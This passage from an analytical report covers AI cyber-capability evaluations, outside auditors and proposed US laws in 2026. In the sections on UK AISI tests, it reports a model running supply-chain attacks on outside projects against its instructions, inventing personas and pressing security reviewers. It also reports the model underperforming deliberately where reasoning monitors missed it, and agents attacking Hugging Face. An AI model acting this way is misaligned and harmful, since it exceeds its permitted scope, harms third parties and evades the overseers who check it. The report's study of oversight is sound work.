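OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of the products while people might still be exposed, so outsiders can't repeat the attacks. The makers could confirm that the flaws were real and serious, and OpenAI could publish the details once patches are in place. OpenAI also did not say how many targets its experts tried, which matters because two successes out of two would be stronger evidence than two out of ten.

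### Irregular's results

Irregular ran three sets of tests. The most relevant, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges require a zero-day. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
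|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 15% | 38% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but that is a small sample. A model able to solve 35% of such challenges would still have about a 5% chance of failing all seven.

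Some of the flaws Astra found were serious. One, in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app that was only allowed to read text messages to change or delete them. It also took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

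On ten longer scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was about the same as Sol's, at 52% compared with 51%. That weakness matters for hardened targets, whose defenders are looking for intruders.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". It did not explain which protections a target needs to count as fully hardened.

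### How well the evidence fits the definition

OpenAI's summary of its claim is looser than its definition of Critical. The summary follows the first of the definition's two conditions, which concerns zero-day exploits, but omits the words "all severity levels" and "critical". The full definition is the better standard for judging the claim.

The evidence is strongest for "without human intervention". People chose the targets, supplied the source code and told Astra to try again on the official browser, but they did not help it find or exploit the flaws. A very strict reader could count the instruction to try again as intervention, but it only specified what to attack, and an attacker without technical skill could have given it.

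Only the two expert-led exercises clearly involved hardened systems, and OpenAI designed, ran and judged both. Their targets, the official browser and the operating system, had modern protections, which OpenAI reports that Astra defeated. The browser engine in Irregular's test ran without its sandbox, and the components in Sandbox Bench would normally have further barriers around them.

The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that the definition requires "many" systems, and Astra succeeded against only two hardened products. Astra also found zero-days in databases, phones and other software, which makes it more plausible that the two successes reflect a general ability. OpenAI could also argue that one attack on a popular browser reaches many systems, because the browser runs on a huge number of computers. But the definition doesn't say whether to count products or machines.

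"All severity levels" is hard to apply because OpenAI did not publish a severity rating for each flaw. Taking over a computer through its browser is about as serious as a browser flaw can be, and tampering with text messages is much less serious. Astra has evidently exploited flaws at both ends of the scale. It is a matter of judgement whether it can do so at every level in hardened systems, and whether a browser counts as a "critical system", since the phrase may suggest a power grid or a bank.

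Irregular's result suggests that Astra's success against hardened targets is far from routine, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because Astra could fail on one set of targets and succeed on another. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, with web access and a team of helper agents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. If Irregular also allowed less time or computing power, it might have missed abilities that OpenAI's experts brought out.

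OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was Critical was therefore reasonable, though it did not necessarily follow from the company's definition. Because the stakes were so high, it made sense to respond to the doubt with stronger safeguards.

### The British test of a hardened network

OpenAI published much less evidence for the second condition, which concerns new strategies for a complete attack on a hardened target when the model is given only a high-level goal. UK AISI supplied some on 1 December, three months after the claim. UK AISI and the security company SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

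Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the exercise. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. Unlike The Last Ones, the network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, it has no attack route planted by its designers. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must take over the research section by recovering an encoded form of the administrator's password.

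Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra completed the attack in all 11 runs that reached the end. An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. Calculated the same way as for the spring tests, the 95% interval for Astra's true success rate is about 72% to 100%. A typical successful Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

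The models had no instructions beyond the goal. They formed and tested theories about how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network.

This fits "novel strategies" and "only a high level desired goal" well, but "end-to-end" less well. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to test.

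"Hardened" is open to dispute here too. The institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the patches released from September onwards. The network had no security team to notice the attack and respond. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. He also advised organisations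 to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

Zero Energy makes OpenAI's claim more credible, and UK AISI, a government body with no stake in Astra's sales, produced the evidence. However, the evidence came too late to inform Astra's release. UK AISI also didn't set out to decide whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical, so no public body has confirmed that label.

### The simulated supply-chain attacks

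UK AISI's earlier tests of Astra examined its conduct, specifically whether it would attack outsiders to get the answer to a difficult hacking exercise. The exercise took place in a simulated environment where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the environment's responses, so Astra never touched a real system. Because there was no working software behind those responses, a successful attack in the simulation is poor evidence of technical skill.

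Astra often tried a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes a typical run in which the model chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code and invented people to submit it. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or argued against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

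The published rates look inconsistent. OpenAI's system card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), while UK AISI's report of 28 September found complete attacks in 29.2% of runs. The UK AISI report also gives separate results for the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack.

| Runs | Original instructions | Clearer limits on what to attack |
|---|---|---|
| System card, 3 September | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
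| UK AISI report, main result | 29.2% | – |
| UK AISI report, ten selected scenarios | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 29.2%. The two figures most plausibly differ because they come from different mixes of scenarios, since the rate rose to 52% in the ten scenarios that produced the most attacks. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. The clearer instructions also differed, as the card's version ruled out internet access more explicitly, while the later version prohibited everything not on a list. The figures shouldn't be averaged, but in both cases clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks without ending them.

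OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. In UK AISI's tests, Astra did worse, completing supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to explain how its test related to Astra's training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

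Astra may also have attacked because it realised that the targets were fake. It often considered this possibility in its written reasoning and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI considered this the main limitation of its results. But the institute thought, partly because of earlier incidents, that Astra might behave the same way outside a simulation.

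### Deliberate underperformance

When instructed to do badly on a test and hide it, Astra can do so without OpenAI's monitors reliably noticing. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence for a claim of "not reached". OpenAI tested this with multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI did not report Astra doing this without instructions, and its claim that Astra reached Critical is based on what the model succeeded in doing.

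## Autumn 2026: hired auditors and evaluators inside the companies

No public body has confirmed that Astra is Critical, and few governments have enough specialists to check many such claims. Private organisations could do some of this checking. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their companies, and six American companies promised the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. The developers still chose which evaluators came in and negotiated what those evaluators could see and publish.

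### Four levels of assurance

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a detailed plan for private auditing. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Under the plan, auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims using information the public can't see. The plan defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level doesn't mean a developer is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that the developer's safeguards are poor.

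| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, their written reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
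| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit at the lowest level can be enough to confirm a claim of "reached", but it is a poor basis for "not reached". Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit at this level concluding that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but a system could pass that audit and still have the ability.

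At level 2, auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's tests. They would also use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. This matters because versions differ. UK AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack that the April version had failed. With access to the model's internals, auditors could also look for deliberate underperformance. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning mostly missed it.

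Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They think level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments begin soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. The leading developers could easily afford this, but ten level 2 audits would use up CAISSI's annual budget.

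The plan also says an audit's conclusions should lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, contributed to the paper. They have relevant experience, but their organisations stand to gain influence if companies adopt the paper's advice.

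### What reviewers found with more access

A compliance review is a narrower check of whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) argued that such reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also identified costs, risks to confidential information and possible damage to a company's reputation. Documents can show that a company has a rule, but a reviewer usually needs decision records and interviews to find out whether staff followed it.

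METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's case that its models are acceptably safe. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. In May METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another report because it expected Anthropic to revise that one as well. So a reviewer who only reads documents can still get a company to correct its argument.

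For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also had access to models that the public could not use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. The report concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers, not the risk that customers would use them to hack.

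The clearest case of an outside evaluator doubting a threshold claim concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

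METR could see how the public report differed from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

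METR wrote a second report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate. He says the unreleased models make it hard to believe that there was a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, though the public models alone could suggest that.

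Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

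Evidence of hacking capability is easier to release eventually than details of a method for training better models, which may stay valuable for years. A developer can publish an exploit after the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the patch. An auditor of a cyber claim could therefore set a date for publishing the evidence it withholds.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how the company trained them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, in which Amodei compared the arrangement to government supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, the head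 of OpenAI, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had also started work and that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was working as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

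NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these publicly, without revealing the redacted material.

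On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The table gives the main terms for four of the evaluators now working with the two developers.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
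| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

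Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets access only for a particular project. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and can set its own priorities only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo's six-person team has four months.

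The agreements do little to check developers' claims about cyber thresholds. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. These assessments might show whether a model is likely to attack someone without instructions, as happened at Hugging Face, but not whether it could break into many hardened systems when asked. METR's access at Anthropic is probably broad enough to examine hacking tests, but Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold to compare the results with.

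Under its publication terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The terms protect OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but they also mean that a worker's account of a skipped test may never reach the public if the company left no record of it.

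In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. California protects staff who report certain dangers to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but that protection may not cover staff who tell a private evaluator.

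Developers can also end these arrangements. Before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. NDTV's account of the terms doesn't mention any protection against dismissal, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. OpenAI could end its arrangement with Apollo by declining to renew a four-month project. Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors fits the evaluators' access better than their authority, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

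### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

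- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, and ensures that they don't hack in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company deals with the issues they find.

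The auditor's task, much like the one in the Illinois law, is to check procedures rather than the difficulty of the tests. The board committee could still be useful because findings that managers would prefer to ignore would reach directors, who can order changes that an evaluator can only recommend.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards themselves. They also agreed that it "may make sense" to put the commitments into law as the technology develops. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting the accord, and Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access.

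### Who chooses and pays the checker

A developer that hires an evaluator can influence it through money, access and the text of the report. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but a harsh report could still endanger a valuable partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

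METR avoids part of this problem. It says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free computing credits. It still needs the companies' cooperation, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

METR's November findings are evidence that it can criticise a company it relies on for access. It said that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, and it did so in the month Anthropic planned to go public. But the finding also supported Amodei's public argument that AI was advancing too quickly, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic strongly disputed would be a harder test of METR's independence.

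Financial auditors have faced the same conflict for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. The White House accord has a board committee, but its text doesn't make that committee responsible for choosing the auditor.

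### Remedies and the evidence for them

A right to publish is the easiest remedy, and METR already has a version of it at Anthropic. Developers object that evaluators may leak secrets. The concern is reasonable. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Redactions reduce this risk, but they can remove the evidence that readers need. A regulator or another neutral party could decide which redactions to allow, but neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's provides for this.

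The regulator, rather than the developer, could choose the auditor. South Korea does this for many listed companies, which choose their own auditor for six years and then accept one that the regulator designates for three. *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) found that, under an earlier version of the system, companies with designated auditors showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings than companies that chose their own. But the regulator had often intervened because of warning signs, so the extra attention may have made those companies more careful.

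Having a regulator assign evaluators to developers works only if the regulator can recognise a good evaluator and has several to choose from. There are few evaluators in AI, and developers may resist giving secrets to one they don't trust. Mingyan Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres would add candidates.

Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing one client. The best evidence for combining assignment with pooled fees comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned an auditor who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might recheck the readings.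 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pooled fees achieved alone. Rechecking a smoke reading is also much easier than repeating months of work on an AI model.

At level 3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want payment to come from a source other than the developer. A fund would still need someone to set the fees and decide how much testing each model should get. If the developers ran the fund together, they could keep it too small to pay for thorough work.

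Rotation limits how long an auditor works with the same client, so that the two don't grow too comfortable with each other. American law requires the partner leading an audit to step aside after five years, and the European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten, with extensions in some cases. The evidence for changing firms is weak. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors in Italy worked longer hours, and that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a switch than later. In AI, where few evaluators know a developer's systems well, frequent rotation could replace an experienced team with one that misses more. Rotating individual staff would lose less knowledge than changing the whole firm.

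Liability would let people who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor. It could make auditors more thorough, or make their conclusions so cautious that readers learn little from them. One large claim could also force a small non-profit auditor to close. Losing an auditor has lasting effects in a concentrated market. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal case over its Enron work, four large accounting firms remained. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, so careless auditors could still be sued.

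Financial auditing offers better evidence for inspecting the auditors. Some governments have refused to let the American oversight board inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI auditing, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's registry won't fill this role, because the state won't assess auditors' competence before registering them. An inspector might also catch faults like the one at Irregular before they affected several developers' tests.

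Inspectors need a standard for judging an audit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. She was writing about the loss of human control over AI, for which tests are especially immature. Cyber claims are easier to test, but OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify how many counts as "many", whereas financial auditors can rely on accounting rules that define revenue. Developers could fix that part of the problem themselves by stating in advance the number and kind of targets, the time and computing power allowed, and the success rate that would put a model over the threshold.

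## Autumn 2026: proposals for mandatory review, and the options compared

No American law requires developers to submit their models to the government's review of hacking ability, or to wait for outside evaluators to finish before releasing a model. In autumn 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed to change that. The most direct proposal, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release.

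### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* dates the introduction to 18 September, the day Gottheimer announced the bill. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. In June he welcomed Executive Order 14409 as a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

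MeriTalk describes how the review would work:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys one it has substantially modified, it gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
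3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. One 30-day extension is possible.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
5. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Under the executive order, a developer can ignore the NSA's findings, whereas the bill would make the NSA's recommendations conditions of release. The agency might recommend a modest change, such as a better filter, or one that amounts to a ban, such as removing the model's ability to write exploits. The bill's effect would therefore depend largely on what the NSA is allowed to recommend and how a developer could contest it.

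Allowing developers to deploy if the agency misses its deadline protects them from stalling, but it also lets models through before their review is finished when the agency is overworked. A developer could exploit this by answering questions slowly, unless the review period pauses while the NSA waits for information.

The bill's main advantage over the state laws is that the NSA would review every covered model, even one whose developer had mistakenly reported "not reached". But the review would take place before release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The NSA would have had no reason to review that model unless the regulations treated internal use as deployment.

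The definition of a substantial modification could matter as much as the definition of a covered model. Under a broad definition, a developer that updates its model every month could spend most of the year under review, while a narrow one could let the developer submit a modest model and later, without another review, add tools or training that make it much better at hacking.

### Astra under the bill's deadlines

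OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. The table shows when a review would have ended if the bill had been in force and OpenAI had given the NSA a testable version on the first day.

| Day of handover | End of 30-day review | End with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, when OpenAI said "cannot rule out" | 6 September | 6 October |
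| 1 September, when OpenAI said "reached" | 1 October | 31 October |

If OpenAI had handed over the model on 7 August, the review would have delayed the release by three days, or 33 with the extension. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure of its claim, the delay would have been 28 days, or 58 with the extension. A compulsory review would therefore reward developers for handing over a model as soon as they suspect it is dangerous.

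The earlier date probably makes the bill look better than it should. OpenAI was still strengthening Astra's safeguards in August, so the NSA could have started measuring what the model could do but could not have judged safeguards that didn't exist yet. The deadline also applies only to the government's work, and the developer could need several more weeks to carry out the recommendations.

Thirty days is enough to run difficult tests but probably too little to design them. A typical successful Astra run on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened practice network, took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about 21 days one after another, and testers can run several at once. But UK AISI published those results three months after OpenAI's claim. The NSA would need comparable networks ready before a model arrived, and harder ones in preparation for the next model.

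### Rival bills and the Cantwell–Rounds letter

Other proposals give the checking to different bodies.

| Proposal | Who checks | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Make release depend on its recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organisations | Require audits and transparency reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Bar deployment by developers that don't take part in its tests |
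| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers report their own incidents | Order a company to slow or shut down a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | Ask a federal judge to halt a model |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. Under its text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a licensed organisation would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. This assessment would go further than the Illinois audit, which covers only whether a company complied with its framework. For example, an assessor could object to a threshold too vague to test.

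The bill would also override the disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises this and notes that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, and was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

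The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, demands the most from developers. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas California's maximum is $1 million for a single violation.

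The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, deals with models that have already become a problem. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require companies to build the technical means to carry one out. This power could help if a review before release had missed a danger, but officials would have to notice the danger in time.

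On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, they asked for faster work on safety standards at NIST and enough money and expertise for its testing centre, CAISSI. They also wanted CAISSI and the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to that capacity. Their plan also included defensive uses of AI.

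In their letter, which has no legal force, the senators asked the administration to build the testing capacity that any compulsory review would need. Cantwell had gone further on her own six days earlier. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says her framework would have independent auditors verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model. Developers would also have to give qualified testers the access they needed.

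*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a scale of AI hazards, since no common measure exists. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish the scale within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. A well-written scale could settle questions that OpenAI's definition of Critical leaves open, including how many systems count as "many", but six months is a short time to agree on the answers.

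### Companies, the White House and the new Congress

According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Reuters reported on 9 September that the company was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. This is consistent with its objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024, when it argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. National rules also suit a company that prefers one set of rules to several. Supporting mandatory rules doesn't commit a company to accepting a government veto over its releases.

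Anthropic has been more specific about a veto. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill the company gave to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger. The harm would have to reach the scale set in California's SB 53 (over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion) and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

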